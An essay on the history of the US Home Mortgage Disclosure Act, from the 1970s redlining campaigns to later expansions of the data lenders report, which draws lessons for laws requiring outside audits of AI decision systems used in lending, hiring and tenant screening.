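# Mortgage lending disclosure as a precedent for requiring outside audits of AI decision systems

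## What redlining was, and what an audit of an AI decision system is

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) is a 1975 American law that requires lenders to publish data on their home loans. Neighbourhood groups campaigned for it because they believed that lenders were redlining, which means refusing or restricting loans in a neighbourhood regardless of the merits of the borrower or the house. Lawmakers now face a related problem with software that helps decide who gets a loan, a job or a flat. One common proposal is to require firms that use such software to undergo outside audits. HMDA's half-century of practice is an obvious place to look for lessons, but it is only a partial precedent because the Act has required disclosure and never an audit.

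### Getting a home loan in the 1970s

The biggest home lenders of the time were savings and loan associations, which took in household savings and lent them out mostly as mortgages. At the end of 1973 they held 48.4 per cent of private lenders' loans on small houses, according to McKinney and Pap's *An Analysis of the Effectiveness of the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act* (1978).

A family that wanted one of these loans had to get past several people, starting with the real estate broker. *Mortgage Money* (1974), a report by the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, a federal fact-finding agency, describes this process in detail, drawing on staff interviews with brokers, lenders and buyers in Hartford, Connecticut. Brokers worked for the seller, but they also sent buyers to lenders, and they screened those buyers because they wanted lenders to keep accepting their referrals. Eleven Hartford brokers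 said that lenders expected them to do this. Lending standards differed between institutions, and even between branches of the same one, so brokers had to guess which buyers would qualify, and they guessed cautiously. They also admitted that they ran credit checks on minority families automatically, but on white families only when special circumstances seemed to call for it.

The buyer next talked informally with a loan officer, before there was any application. One savings and loan president told the Commission's staff that only "eligible" people could apply. When they asked what that meant, he said eligibility depended on his "feeling about the applicant". Loan officers also had reason to be cautious, since defaults on the loans they recommended could hold back their careers.

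If the buyer got as far as a formal application, the lender checked their credit and an appraiser valued the house, taking the street into account. On a standard form of the day, appraisers recorded whether the neighbourhood trend was "improving, stable, or declining". McKinney and Pap argue that people in the business often used such words to talk about race.

Last, a loan committee of senior officers decided on the application, nearly always following the loan officer's recommendation. Branch managers at one Hartford savings and loan told the Commission that the committee approved 80 to 85 per cent of what they sent up. That figure leaves out the families whom the broker and the loan officer had already turned away. Many of the senior officers whom McKinney and Pap interviewed around Cleveland said that they looked at applications one at a time and had not known their own lending pattern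 until they had to compile the figures for HMDA.

### Redlining and disinvestment

A lender could redline a neighbourhood without banning loans there. In 1975 Governor Dan Walker of Illinois gave a Senate committee a list of eleven methods, which McKinney and Pap reprint. A lender could ask for a larger down payment than it did elsewhere, or for repayment in fewer years. It could refuse to lend on houses above a certain age, or to make loans below a certain size, in neighbourhoods where most houses were old and cheap. It could also delay the appraisal to discourage the buyer.

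In everyday use, redlining means denying people credit because of where they live, even if they personally qualify (Federal Reserve History, *Redlining*, 2023). The legal meaning is based on race or national origin. A 1994 joint policy statement by federal regulators, quoted by the National Fair Housing Alliance (2022), defined redlining as refusing home loans, or offering worse terms, because of the predominant race or national origin of a neighbourhood's residents. The two meanings overlapped heavily in practice, and the government contributed to that overlap. The Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages from 1934, warned in its 1938 manual that the "infiltration of inharmonious racial groups" was a credit risk.

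People already disagreed in the 1970s about how far race explained redlining. McKinney and Pap asked 29 lenders and 15 housing organisations in Cuyahoga County, which contains Cleveland, what sort of area they would expect lenders to redline. Two-thirds of the organisations mentioned racial or ethnic tension or change. Only three of the lenders did; the lenders talked more about poor upkeep and crime. About half the lenders said that redlining did not exist in the county or that they did not know whether it did. But the lenders and organisations that were willing to name areas named much the same ones, mostly Black or racially mixed, and none named an identifiably white area. A count of loans by neighbourhood can confirm such a list of areas, but it does little to settle the argument about causes.

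Disinvestment, the broader complaint, means taking deposits from a neighbourhood while lending little of the money back to it. *The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act at Thirty-Five* (Fishbein and Essene, 2010) traces the demand for HMDA to community leaders who thought that lenders were doing this deliberately, in places with creditworthy borrowers and sound houses. The housing organisations around Cleveland described how disinvestment reinforced itself. Without loans, owners could not easily sell, so prices fell and upkeep stopped, which brought about the decline that lenders had expected.

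This makes the later evidence hard to interpret, since falling prices in an area that lenders had left do not show that the lenders were right to leave. Credit software that learns from past loans has a similar problem, because nobody found out whether the people lenders turned away would have repaid.

### Why a single refusal proves so little

A Black couple in Hartford answered an advertisement for a house. The broker asked about the husband's job and income, told them they did not meet the "income standards of the community", and said he had nothing suitable. He did not mention the price or ask about their savings, which came to $5,000. It occurred to them only afterwards that he might have discriminated. No lender had refused them, and there was no written record of what had happened. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights thought so few minority families complained because they rarely knew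 the precise reason for a refusal and had few objective grounds for complaint.

An applicant who knew the reason for a refusal could still be unable to tell whether it was discriminatory. Another Black couple, with a joint income of $18,700 and a 20 per cent down payment, applied for a loan on a $32,000 house. A white loan officer refused them because he thought their $3,000 debt was too much to carry on top of the mortgage. A different lender then gave them a mortgage. Prejudice could explain the refusal, but so could a disagreement between lenders about how much debt was too much. To tell which it was, the couple would have had to know how the officer treated white applicants with similar debts. The Commission found that he advised all minority families to save $15,000 before trying to buy, which suggests prejudice, but a couple who met him once had no way of learning this.

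Some people had suspicions but kept quiet. One Black broker applied for her own mortgage with a lender she regularly sent clients to, and met unusual delays and demands for documents. She quickly got a loan elsewhere and let the matter drop because she needed to keep working with the first lender.

Buyers could sue over redlining, and in 1976 a federal court in Ohio held that refusing loans in areas where minority groups were concentrated violated the Fair Housing Act. But McKinney and Pap point out that courts were too slow to save a purchase. A purchase agreement gave the buyer a limited number of days to find the money, after which the agreement was void and the seller could sell to anyone. The house was gone long before a court could rule, so it usually made more sense for the buyer to look for another one than to sue.

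### The same difficulty with software

An AI decision system is software in use that makes, scores or strongly shapes decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. The definition includes software that strongly shapes decisions because it can influence an outcome that someone else formally decides, just as a loan officer can influence a loan committee's decision. If a recruiter rarely looks below the top thirty names on a ranked list, the ranking largely determines who is rejected, even if a person signs the rejection letters.

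The deployer is the organisation that uses a system to make decisions about people, and the vendor is the one that builds or sells it. An employer that buys a CV-ranking tool is a deployer, while a bank that builds its own credit model is both. The distinction matters for an audit because the two have different information. The vendor knows how its product works and may see how it behaves for many customers. In hiring, the deployer chooses the cut-off score and knows who got the job. Mortgage lending had a weaker version of this split. The appraisal form came from a federal corporation that bought mortgages, and lenders who hoped to sell it their loans had to meet standards they had not written.

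A person rejected by such a system is in much the same position as the Hartford couples. Suppose a landlord turns down a woman's application for a flat after buying a score on her from a tenant-screening company. She may not know the score exists, and even if she does, she cannot see other applicants' scores or the landlord's cutoff. The landlord may not know how the company calculated the score. Even where the law entitles an applicant to a reason, as it does for credit in the United States, a reason such as "too much debt" does not show how the software treated other people with the same debt. By the time the woman could find out, someone else would be living in the flat. With hiring software, as with the broker, there may also be no visible refusal, because a candidate ranked far down a list may never hear back.

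Software is easier to examine than a loan officer's "feeling about the applicant" in one respect, because investigators can re-run it. An investigator with access to a scoring system can submit the same application twice, with one detail changed, and see whether the score changes. This test works only if the firm has kept the version it was using at the time, and it misses anything people did before or after the software scored the application. It also requires someone with the right to request it, which a rejected applicant does not have.

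### The laws, and two meanings of discrimination

Four American laws come up repeatedly in the history of mortgage lending. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status or national origin (Federal Register, 2026) in selling, renting or financing homes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids discrimination in credit generally, and regulators implement it through Regulation B. HMDA requires lenders to publish data on their home loans but sets no lending standard. The Community Reinvestment Act (CRA) of 1977 requires banks to help meet local credit needs and regulators to consider a bank's record when it applies to merge or expand.

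Discrimination has two legal meanings. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because they belong to a protected group (one the law forbids discriminating against, such as a race or sex). The Hartford brokers who automatically ran credit checks only on minority families were doing this. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule harms one protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Some Hartford lenders would not reliably count overtime or second jobs as income, whoever the applicant was. Minority families relied on such earnings more often, and the federal board that oversaw savings and loans warned in 1973 that automatically discounting them might be "racially discriminatory in effect". The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights noted that the Federal Housing Administration counted overtime when it was a regular part of the job, which weakens a lender's possible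 defense that overtime may not last.

Regulators class redlining as disparate treatment, although several methods on Governor Walker's list, such as a minimum loan size, are neutral on their face and would be easier to challenge for their impact. The issue is sharper with software, because a model with no field for race can still mark down whole postcodes. Whether that is illegal depends partly on which statute applies. *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*, a bulletin from NCSHA, an association of state housing agencies, reports that the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. But the notice at the head of *12 CFR Part 1002*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's text of Regulation B, announces an April 2026 rule that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not.

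### Disclosure, audit, supervision and lawsuit

People who draft laws on this subject have four instruments to choose from, and it is easy to run them together.

Public disclosure of outcomes means that a firm publishes what happened, such as how many loans it made in each area, and leaves readers to interpret it. HMDA requires this kind of disclosure. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation C*, a handbook chapter for bank examiners, states that HMDA "does not prohibit any specific lender activity" and relies on public scrutiny for its effect. Fishbein and Essene compare the data to a thermometer, which gives a reading but no diagnosis. Still, no one had such data before, and a neighbourhood group with a lender's figures could see a pattern that no single applicant could, and that the lender's own committee might have missed.

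An outside audit is a check of a system against stated criteria by someone independent of its deployer and vendor. Aggregate totals are seldom enough, so an auditor may need to run test cases, examine how the vendor built the system, or compare its scores with what later happened to the people it scored. The auditor then reports whether the system met the criteria. An auditor picked and paid by the vendor may not be very independent, and any system will pass if the criteria are loose enough.

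Supervision is routine inspection by a regulator that needs no complaint or suspicion to begin. A bank supervisor can call for files and, unlike a private auditor, can penalise the bank for violations it finds. Regulators supervised American banks long before HMDA, but that did not mean they looked hard for discrimination. According to Federal Reserve History, a consultant to the Federal Reserve reported in 1978 that its examiners showed "mild hostility" to civil rights compliance. The Federal Reserve set up a specialised enforcement programme only after such criticism.

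A lawsuit examines past conduct in response to a particular grievance. Its main advantage is that a court can order a lender or a software vendor to hand over records they would never publish, and can then award damages or order a change. But a lawsuit needs a claimant with enough evidence to begin, and home buyers who were refused a mortgage usually lacked it.

The instruments can support one another. A supervisor may use published figures to decide which lender to visit, and a claimant may use them to make a comparison she could not make alone. The CFPB's *§ 1003.1 Authority, purpose, and scope* now lists help in identifying "possible discriminatory lending patterns" among HMDA's purposes. But the Act never gave an independent examiner the right to open a lender's files and test its criteria. Its history can therefore teach us a good deal about what firms should report and how the public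 can use that information, but almost nothing about how to choose an auditor, who should pay, or what to do about an auditor who passes a bad system.

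## How neighbourhood groups won a disclosure law, 1972 to 1975

Gale Cincotta, who led the campaign for HMDA, became interested in mortgage lending because of schools. She had six sons and lived in Austin, on the West Side of Chicago, where she learned that the city spent $250 a year on each pupil in Austin and $650 in other schools. She realised that school quality depended on the value of nearby houses. In the 1960s estate agents were urging white owners in Austin to sell before prices fell or the banks stopped lending there. Cincotta and Shel Trapp, a community organiser, founded the Organization for a Better Austin. In 1972 they and Anne-Marie Douglas set up the National Training and Information Center and began to build National People's Action, a coalition that eventually included some 300 community groups.

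*Data as Power*, by the Woodstock Institute, recalls that the Chicago groups organised across racial lines. It helped that so many kinds of neighbourhood had the same complaint. In a June 1975 report included in the White House file on the bill (Cannon 1975, *S. 1281*), the Senate Banking Committee wrote that redlined areas tended to be middle-class or blue-collar, with old but well-built houses, and that their residents might be Black, white-ethnic or mixed. Governor Walker of Illinois told the committee that minority areas had put up with redlining for many years, and that it had only recently spread to middle-class ones.

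Cincotta's people were known for "hits", noisy protests at the offices, and sometimes the homes, of officials and executives who refused to meet them. Fishbein and Essene note that neighbourhood groups were more cooperative at other times. Either way, once a lender agreed to meet, the groups needed figures to support their case.

### Counting loans by hand

In most of the country, a county office called the recorder of deeds keeps a public record of property sales and mortgages. Volunteers went through these records one at a time, noted who had lent on which house, and sorted the results by lender and neighbourhood. The Senate committee called the work "extremely time-consuming".

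Lenders could dismiss the results fairly easily. According to Fishbein and Essene, the information in the records differed from county to county and the searches were hard to replicate. Groups in different cities might therefore not have been counting quite the same thing. The records also covered only loans that lenders had made, so they could not disprove a lender's claim that it had none in a neighbourhood because nobody there had asked for one.

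The campaigners had an advantage over people worried about hiring or tenant-screening software, because a mortgage leaves a public record with the lender's name on it. No county office lists the job applicants whom a ranking tool put at the bottom, so an outside group cannot count them even roughly without the deployer's help.

By spring 1975 the Senate committee had evidence from at least fifteen cities, some of it from computerised studies by better-funded organisations. The figures below come from the committee's report in Cannon's file.

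| City | Who did the counting | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| St Louis | Phoenix Fund | Savings and loan associations cut their lending in the city by almost 75 per cent between 1960 and 1974. It fell by almost half from 1973 to 1974, while savings in the city rose 15 per cent. |
| Chicago | Community groups and two state commissions | In one postcode, local institutions took in $64.5 million of savings and provided $172,000 of loans. |
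| Indianapolis | Coalition to End Neighborhood Discrimination | One of the largest savings and loans lent $41 in outer areas for every dollar in older neighbourhoods. |
| Washington | Library of Congress, for the committee's staff | Of every dollar that city-based institutions lent in 1973, about ten cents stayed in the city. |

The pattern is consistent, but some of these numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. A ratio of 41 to 1 means little unless we know how many houses changed hands in each area, and most new houses were being built in the suburbs. The Chicago comparison is between savings, which build up over many years, and loans, which a lender may count for a single year.

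The Library of Congress reported that one lender, Home Federal, had lent 26.7 per cent of its savings in the District of Columbia in 1973. Home Federal's president disputed this in a letter to the *Washington Post*, saying that about 42 per cent of its loan dollars were invested there. Both figures could be right, because the first covered one year's lending and the second covered every loan still on the books. The committee preferred recent loans, since a mortgage from 1960 was "small comfort" to someone looking for one in 1975. But no rule required lenders to use that measure, so they used the one that suited them. An audit of an AI decision system would have the same problem if the law let each deployer choose its own period and denominator.

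### What Baltimore could do with complete records

Baltimore's evidence was much better because a commercial reporting service already kept the city's property transfers on computer. The city's housing department could use these records to analyse every mortgage made in Baltimore City and the surrounding county in 1970 and 1972. The department sorted the mortgages by lender and by census tract, a small area, usually of a few thousand people, for which the US census publishes figures.

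Robert Embry, the housing commissioner, told senators what the study had turned up. The prevailing policy among lenders was to make no loan under $15,000, in a city where three-quarters of the housing market was below that price. Some would not lend on a house more than 20 years old or less than 18 feet wide. Almost two-thirds of Baltimore's houses dated from before 1939, and many were terraced houses 12 to 16 feet wide. These rules did not mention race or neighbourhood, yet between them they excluded a large part of the city. Embry thought that lenders had not realised the combined effect of their policies, because they did not keep records in a form that would have revealed it. (Lenders around Cleveland later told McKinney and Pap much the same thing.)

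The city then negotiated with lenders, who agreed to drop the arbitrary rules on age and size, to lend $45 million more than in the previous year, and to join public officials on a committee to review complaints about refusals. If the committee found a complaint valid, it could place the loan with one of the participating firms. Embry also reported that the extra lending had not raised default rates. That is only mildly reassuring, because the loans were at most about three years old at the time.

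Baltimore was the campaign's best case for disclosure. Complete records led investigators to specific rules, which lenders then dropped. But the case was unusual because it depended on a city government with a research staff and the power to call lenders to a meeting. A volunteer group with the same records might have found the lending pattern and got no further.

### Why the demand was for disclosure

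The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which supervised savings and loans, had already banned them from redlining by regulation in 1973. The Senate committee wrote in its report, a copy of which is in Cannon's file, that the ban had "no practical effect" because the Board had no meaningful policy for enforcing it. In 1974 the Board granted a federal charter to Interstate Building Association, a Washington lender, without reviewing its lending pattern, although complaints of redlining were pending. The committee later learned that Interstate had made 99.7 per cent of its 1973 loans outside the city.

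A stronger ban would still have been hard to enforce, because a single refusal proved little. Even officials at the President's budget office, who disliked the bill, conceded this. Supporters argued that disclosure was the only practical way to reveal a pattern of refusals.

Illinois tried both approaches. Governor Walker set up a commission of 16 people from financial institutions and community organisations, and its work led to two state laws against redlining. They were the first in the country, according to the commission's director, Katsaros, in *Happy 50th Birthday, You Ol’ Home Mortgage Disclosure Act!*. Walker also introduced a disclosure bill, which had passed one house of the legislature by June 1975. An aide to Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, phoned to ask what the commission would recommend. Katsaros told him that the first priority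 was a federal law making lenders disclose, by postcode, where they gave mortgages.

Katsaros writes that this idea became HMDA, but the neighbourhood groups had also reached it. Their newsletter first appeared in August 1974 under the name DISCLOSURE. In *Disclosure*, its founding editor, Wysocki, quotes the opening column, where Cincotta called disclosure "our major demand on redlining" and tied it to a general "right to know" in the aftermath of Watergate.

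The groups also had some evidence that disclosure worked as a bargaining tool. Chicago had passed an ordinance requiring any institution that wanted to hold city deposits to disclose where it lent. The first figures, for 1974, showed that one institution held $10.4 million in deposits from 13 redlined neighbourhoods and had made no home loans in them. Another held $16.2 million and had made one loan, for $18,000. One neighbourhood then reached a "greenlining" agreement with five institutions, which promised more loans in older areas in return for pledges of more deposits. The ordinance needed no new regulator because the city was attaching a condition to its own business, as a city could also do when it buys hiring software.

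Local rules were not enough, however. The Senate committee worried that state-chartered lenders would switch to federal charters to escape state disclosure rules. Massachusetts had just announced regulations that went further than Proxmire's bill, and California already collected lending figures by census tract but did not publish them.

A simpler route was for the federal regulator to demand the figures itself. At the House hearings, Fernand St Germain, who chaired the subcommittee on financial institutions, asked the Bank Board's chairman, Thomas Bomar, whether the Board had that authority. In the exchange, which Fishbein and Essene reproduce, Bomar said his attorneys told him that it did, and added, "We have not required it."

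The House committee considered that unwillingness a compelling reason to legislate. Similarly, a statute that merely allows a regulator to order audits of AI systems may change nothing if the regulator is unwilling to order them.

### The hearings, and the case against the bill

Proxmire introduced his bill, S. 1281, in March 1975 and opened four days of hearings on 5 May. Wysocki recalls that more than 150 community leaders from 30 cities in 17 states attended. The printed record, the Senate Banking Committee's *Home mortgage disclosure act of 1975* (1975), takes up two volumes. Cincotta told the senators that regulators needed mandatory disclosure "to effectively monitor the lending industry".

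Proxmire presented the bill as another consumer right-to-know law, like those that made firms list the ingredients of food or the cost of a loan. Fishbein and Essene credit this framing with winning the votes he needed. His committee reasoned that savers who learned that their bank did not lend locally would move their money to one that did, and that this competition would lead more banks to lend locally. The mayor of Inglewood, a racially mixed city in California, said he would be inclined to move his own savings to an institution he knew was lending there. The bill set no quota, and the committee expressly rejected any fixed ratio between a neighbourhood's deposits and its loans.

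Opponents expected the bill to lead to more than disclosure. William O'Connell of the U.S. League of Savings Associations said he was concerned less about disclosure itself than about "the next step", by which he meant credit allocation, where government or political pressure decides where lenders put their money. Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, called the bill unwise. He accepted that lenders should meet legitimate local needs, but argued that they also had to move savings to wherever the economy could use them best, and that a rule of thumb that money should stay local would interfere with this.

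Alan Greenspan, then the President's chief economic adviser, put it more bluntly in a memorandum in Cannon's file. He thought it "harmless" to make lenders publish their total mortgage lending. Only the requirement to identify where the houses were could reveal redlining, and he called that requirement "preposterous" because he thought it invited pressure to make unsound loans.

Senators John Tower, Jake Garn, Jesse Helms and Robert Morgan wrote a long dissent. They thought the bill blamed lenders for urban decline that lenders had mostly not caused. In their view, disinvestment generally came late in a neighbourhood's decline, and no amount of mortgage money would improve its schools or make its streets safer. They also complained that the hearings were lopsided. More than 20 witnesses had blamed lenders, while only four from the industry and one from a federal agency had taken the other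 side. The committee had called none of the academic urban specialists the dissenters wanted to hear. The committee's majority described arbitrary disinvestment as one of many causes of urban decline, a weaker claim than some of the bill's supporters were making.

The dissenters also expected savers to react to the figures, but they feared runs on lenders rather than the competition the committee hoped for. They said some Chicago savings and loans had already failed after concentrating their loans in deteriorating areas, but they named no failed institution and gave no figures, so the claim is hard to assess. The committee said no witness on either side had produced evidence that lending in older neighbourhoods raised the risk of default.

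The argument about cost was more concrete. Few lenders, if any, recorded the census tract of the houses they lent on. First Federal Savings of Chicago had spent two years trying to match its customers' addresses to tracts for its own marketing. It matched 57 per cent at first and about 93 per cent after further work. It estimated that compliance would cost almost $2 per mortgage to set up and about 70 cents per mortgage each year after that. The American Bankers Association estimated a cost of $389 per bank if the law covered only the past two years' loans, and about $180 a year after that.

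These sums are small compared with a mortgage, although a small bank without a computer would have had to search for each address by hand. Lenders may also have exaggerated the difficulty. They had told the committee that reporting where their deposits came from would be too burdensome. But Washington's savings and loan associations published that information when community groups criticised them, and the dissenting senators printed one lender's deposits and loans by postcode to show how fairly it had behaved.

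### The votes, and what the bill lost on the way

The Senate passed the bill on 4 September 1975. Voteview's roll-call entry, *94th Congress > Senate > Vote 382*, gives the margin as 45 to 37 and cites the page of the *Congressional Record*. Fishbein and Essene give 47 to 45, as does the Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Lending Practices to Reduce Discrimination*. The roll-call figure is the one to use. Both of the other accounts draw on the same 2007 book, so 47 to 45 may be a single copied error, or it may belong to a different vote on the bill. Nobody disputes the House result of 31 October, which was 177 to 147.

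Congress enacted the disclosure measure as the third title of *Public Law 94-200* (1975), whose first title extended the government's power to cap interest rates on deposits. The pairing helped the measure because that power was due to expire on 31 December. President Ford's economists wanted a veto, but the budget office advised him to sign, because Treasury officials had warned that a veto would endanger a larger banking reform he cared about. The office added that Congress had weakened or removed several of the most objectionable features, and that the rest would last only four years.

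President Ford signed the bill on December 31, 1975. In his *Statement on Signing a Bill Concerning Financial Institutions* (1976), he strongly supported the aim of exposing discrimination, but he expected the law to impose substantial costs and do "very little" to increase the supply of mortgage money.

The compromises that won these votes were costly. Fishbein and Essene list what the campaigners had wanted and did not get:

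- the race and income of loan applicants
- the source of deposits
- lending by independent mortgage companies, which make home loans but take no deposits
- loans to small businesses
- lending by institutions outside metropolitan areas

The Senate committee itself removed the requirement to report deposits. Carla Hills, the Secretary of Housing and Urban Development, had testified that publishing where a bank made mortgages would help savers, but that the burden of reporting deposits outweighed the benefit. Without deposit data, nobody could use the federal figures to test the original complaint of disinvestment, as people could with the figures disclosed under Chicago's ordinance.

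It is less clear when mortgage companies were dropped from the bill. The Senate committee's version defined a "depository institution" as anyone making a federally related mortgage loan, which seems broad enough to have covered some of them. The final law did not cover them. Hills's own department warned the White House that this would "greatly restrict the usefulness" of the reports, since mortgage companies made so many of the government-insured loans in central cities. A neighbourhood that relied on mortgage companies would appear in the published figures to have hardly any credit.

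The final law kept the requirement to report by census tract, but only where the information was readily available at a reasonable cost. Otherwise, lenders could report by postcode.

### A law with an end date

The Act had a four-year expiry clause, not a five-year one as Fishbein and Essene say. Ford refers to a "4-year life", and Voteview's summary of the bill describes the authority as ending four years after it took effect, which would have been in the middle of 1980. The House Banking Committee had lengthened the period from two years, reasoning that four would be enough to judge whether citizens and officials found the information useful.

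Congress passed the Act on a trial basis but dropped the study that would have supplied evidence of whether it worked. The Senate committee's version would have required the Federal Reserve to study how people used the data and whether lending in older neighbourhoods increased afterwards. The final law, as officials described it to the White House, required the Federal Reserve only to consider whether lenders outside metropolitan areas should report too.

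As the Act's expiry date approached, opponents tried to end it or to narrow what lenders had to report. The Senate Banking Committee's *Home mortgage disclosure amendments of 1980* (1980) records hearings on two bills to extend the Act, and the House Banking Committee's *Home mortgage disclosure act extension amendments* (1980) records three days of evidence that a subcommittee took that April. Congress passed a series of temporary extensions and once let the Act lapse briefly. In 1980, after several very close votes, it renewed the Act for another five years. Fishbein and Essene report that Congress made the Act permanent only in 1987, twelve years after passing it.

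The expiry clause probably helped to get the law signed, given the budget office's advice, and accepting one may be worthwhile for an AI audit law as well. But supporters had to keep getting the law renewed for over a decade, and a short trial helps opponents if the first years are spent setting up systems and arguing about definitions. A drafter who accepts an end date should at least specify who will evaluate the law well before that date, and with what data.

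### What the groups had shown, and what they could only allege

By the end of 1975 the groups and their allies had shown that mortgage lenders were doing very little business in many older city neighbourhoods. Counts in fifteen cities were unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, even if critics could dispute the figures for one lender or one city. Baltimore's housing department had also shown that some lenders applied blanket rules that excluded sound houses.

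The evidence about race was thinner, and the best of it compared neighbourhoods that were otherwise similar. In Washington, Far Northwest, which was 97 per cent white, received three times as many mortgage dollars per head in 1973 as Upper 16th Street, which was 70 per cent Black and which the Senate committee considered comparable. Researchers in Cincinnati followed three areas with similar incomes, education and housing from 1960 to 1974 and concluded that lenders had withdrawn from the Black and racially changing ones. These comparisons suggest that race affected lending, and they are hard to explain by income alone. But there were only a few of them, and lending per head also depends on how many houses come up for sale and how many buyers go to a bank.

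The groups had even less data on how many people had asked for loans. A neighbourhood association in Milwaukee reported on 76 enquiries about loans on the West Side, of which 63 per cent ended in a flat refusal and another 25 per cent in highly unfavourable terms. To show that location was the reason, the association would have needed a matching set of enquiries about houses elsewhere. A witness from Providence explained that written evidence was scarce because nervous couples would "creep out the door" without applying after a loan officer said that the lender was not really in favour of that area.

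No one could show whether lenders began to withdraw before or after the neighbourhood began to decline. The St Louis figures record fifteen years of falling loans, but to establish which came first, someone would have had to compare them with house prices and building conditions over the same years.

The new law showed how much a lender lent in each neighbourhood, but not why. From 1976 anyone could ask a covered lender for its loan totals by neighbourhood, so the lender could no longer object that a volunteer had miscounted the deeds. It could still say that nobody had applied or that the applicants were poor risks, and nobody could check either claim against the published totals because they included no information about applicants.

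## Deciding who must report and what each record holds

The first statements under HMDA came out on 30 September 1976. They gave the number and dollar value of each lender's loans by area over the past financial year, but no information about the people it had turned down. Housing groups in Cleveland and the rest of Cuyahoga County called the date "hit day". The groups had divided 35 lenders among themselves, and that morning they visited every main office to ask for the figures.

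McKinney and Pap spent the first eight months of 1977 studying how people used the disclosures. They interviewed an officer at 29 of the 38 lenders that reported in the county and an official at each of 15 housing organisations, and they drew on a survey of 800 residents. The lenders that declined included the largest mortgage lender among the county's savings and loans, and a major bank that thought discussing its lending policies would be bad publicity. The interviews may therefore make lenders look a little more open than they were.

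### What Cleveland's groups did with the totals

Half of the organisations that focused on redlining had analysed the statements themselves. Most counted each lender's loans in their own neighbourhood and compared the total with that of the previous period, or with that of a nearby community with a different racial make-up. Some compared ordinary mortgages with government-insured ones, because lenders tended to insist on insurance in areas they thought were declining. One group expected a suburb's share of a lender's mortgages in the county to roughly match its share of the county's homes, so a suburb with 4 per cent of the homes, for example, should have about 4 per cent of the mortgages.

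Simple counts like these were enough for bargaining. Nearly all the organisations had met lenders to ask for more loans, and two-thirds of the lenders had dealt with a community group, mostly on good terms. But the counts were poor evidence of redlining. Nearly half of the organisations that had analysed the data thought they were insufficient to prove it, because lenders could always reply that "no one from that part of town asked us for a mortgage loan". The groups had heard many stories to the contrary, including one about a house "on the wrong end of the street", but could not confirm them from the statements.

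More computing power did not help with this. The Cleveland *Plain Dealer*'s market research department began analysing the statements in October 1976, and after three months it had hundreds of pages of printout covering more than a billion dollars of loans. (The median housing organisation in the study had $70,000 a year to spend on everything.) The newspaper divided the number of ordinary mortgages in each postcode by the number of houses there. The suburbs had twice as many mortgages per hundred houses as the city, and more than three times as many as the city's mostly Black east side. Thomas Andrzejewski, who wrote the articles, said the data could neither prove nor disprove redlining. Lenders dismissed his findings as they had the groups' counts, saying they could lend only where houses were for sale and buyers applied.

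The lenders used the figures less than the groups did. Two-thirds had analysed their own statements, but half of those had no particular purpose for the results. Only one had collected other lenders' statements. Another said that the savings and loans had met and agreed that exchanging statements "would only waste paper".

Among residents, 42 per cent had heard of the law, though the survey took place within three months of the newspaper articles. A little over 3 per cent said they had obtained a lender's statement. That would be tens of thousands of people across the county, which is hard to believe, so some probably misremembered or misunderstood the question. Of those who said they had a statement, 28 per cent had used it, or about seven of the 800 people surveyed. In practice, the users were organised groups and a newspaper.

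### The missing denominator

Suppose a lender makes 40 loans in area A and 8 in area B, and the two areas have the same number of houses. Whether the gap suggests unfair treatment depends on how many people applied in each area.

| | Applications | Loans | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area A | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Area B, if few people applied | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Area B, if many people applied | 40 | 8 | 20% |

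Suppose a lender made 40 loans from 50 applications in area A, and 8 loans in area B. If ten people applied in area B, the lender treated the two areas alike, refusing one applicant in five in each. If forty applied, it refused four in five in B. A 1976 disclosure statement would list only the loans made, and the number of applications can't be calculated from those. McKinney and Pap concluded that the basic test for redlining had to compare loans requested with loans made in each tract.

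The *Plain Dealer* had used the number of houses as a substitute denominator. This accounts for the size of an area but not for how often its houses are sold. A street of elderly owners who never move will produce few mortgages, however willing lenders are to lend there.

Counting applications is better, but it still misses people who are discouraged before they apply. Suppose forty families in area B ask about a loan, and brokers and loan officers talk thirty of them out of it before they fill in a form. If the lender then records ten applications and makes eight loans, its approval rate is 80 per cent, though only 20 per cent of the families who asked got a loan. A lender that often discourages people before they apply could therefore report the highest approval rate in its county.

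This makes the definition of an applicant one of the most important choices in a reporting law. McKinney and Pap listed four kinds of buyer who might count: one whom a broker steered away from the neighbourhood, one whom a loan officer screened out before any formal application, one whom a loan officer refused after a credit check and an appraisal, and one whom the loan committee turned down. They thought the problem could probably be solved, since the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already defined the term. But a definition tied to a formal application leaves out the first two kinds of buyer, and the Hartford investigators had found much of the screening at those early stages.

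The lenders seem to have understood how much application data mattered. When asked about possible additions to the law, 35 per cent accepted disclosure of borrowers' race and sex as appropriate, but only 17 per cent accepted disclosure of information about applications. Without prompting, 60 per cent of the housing organisations asked for data on loan demand.

### How the record grew

Regulators had application data well before the public did. In 1976 the National Urban League and other civil rights organisations sued the banking agencies for failing to adopt fair lending rules. Fishbein and Essene report that three agencies settled the next year by agreeing to collect more detailed information for their own use. The agencies kept this information internal until the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* obtained some of it under the Freedom of Information Act. The newspaper published refusal rates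 by race in January 1989.

Later that year Congress replaced HMDA's totals with one line of data for each application, including refusals. The amendment, by Representatives Joseph Kennedy and Henry Gonzalez, failed in committee but then narrowly passed the House. In 2002 a Federal Reserve rule added loan prices. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, moved the rule-making to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and required credit scores, fees and property values, among other things. The CFPB's own 2015 rule added the ratio of an applicant's debts to income.

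| Year the data begin | What lenders began to record | What the data still could not show |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Loan totals by tract or postcode | How many people had applied |
| 1990 | Each application and its outcome, with the applicant's race, sex and income | What the loan cost |
| 2004 | The interest rate on expensive loans, relative to government bonds | Whether the borrower's finances explained the price |
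| 2018 | Credit score, debt ratio, fees and property value | What had happened before the application |

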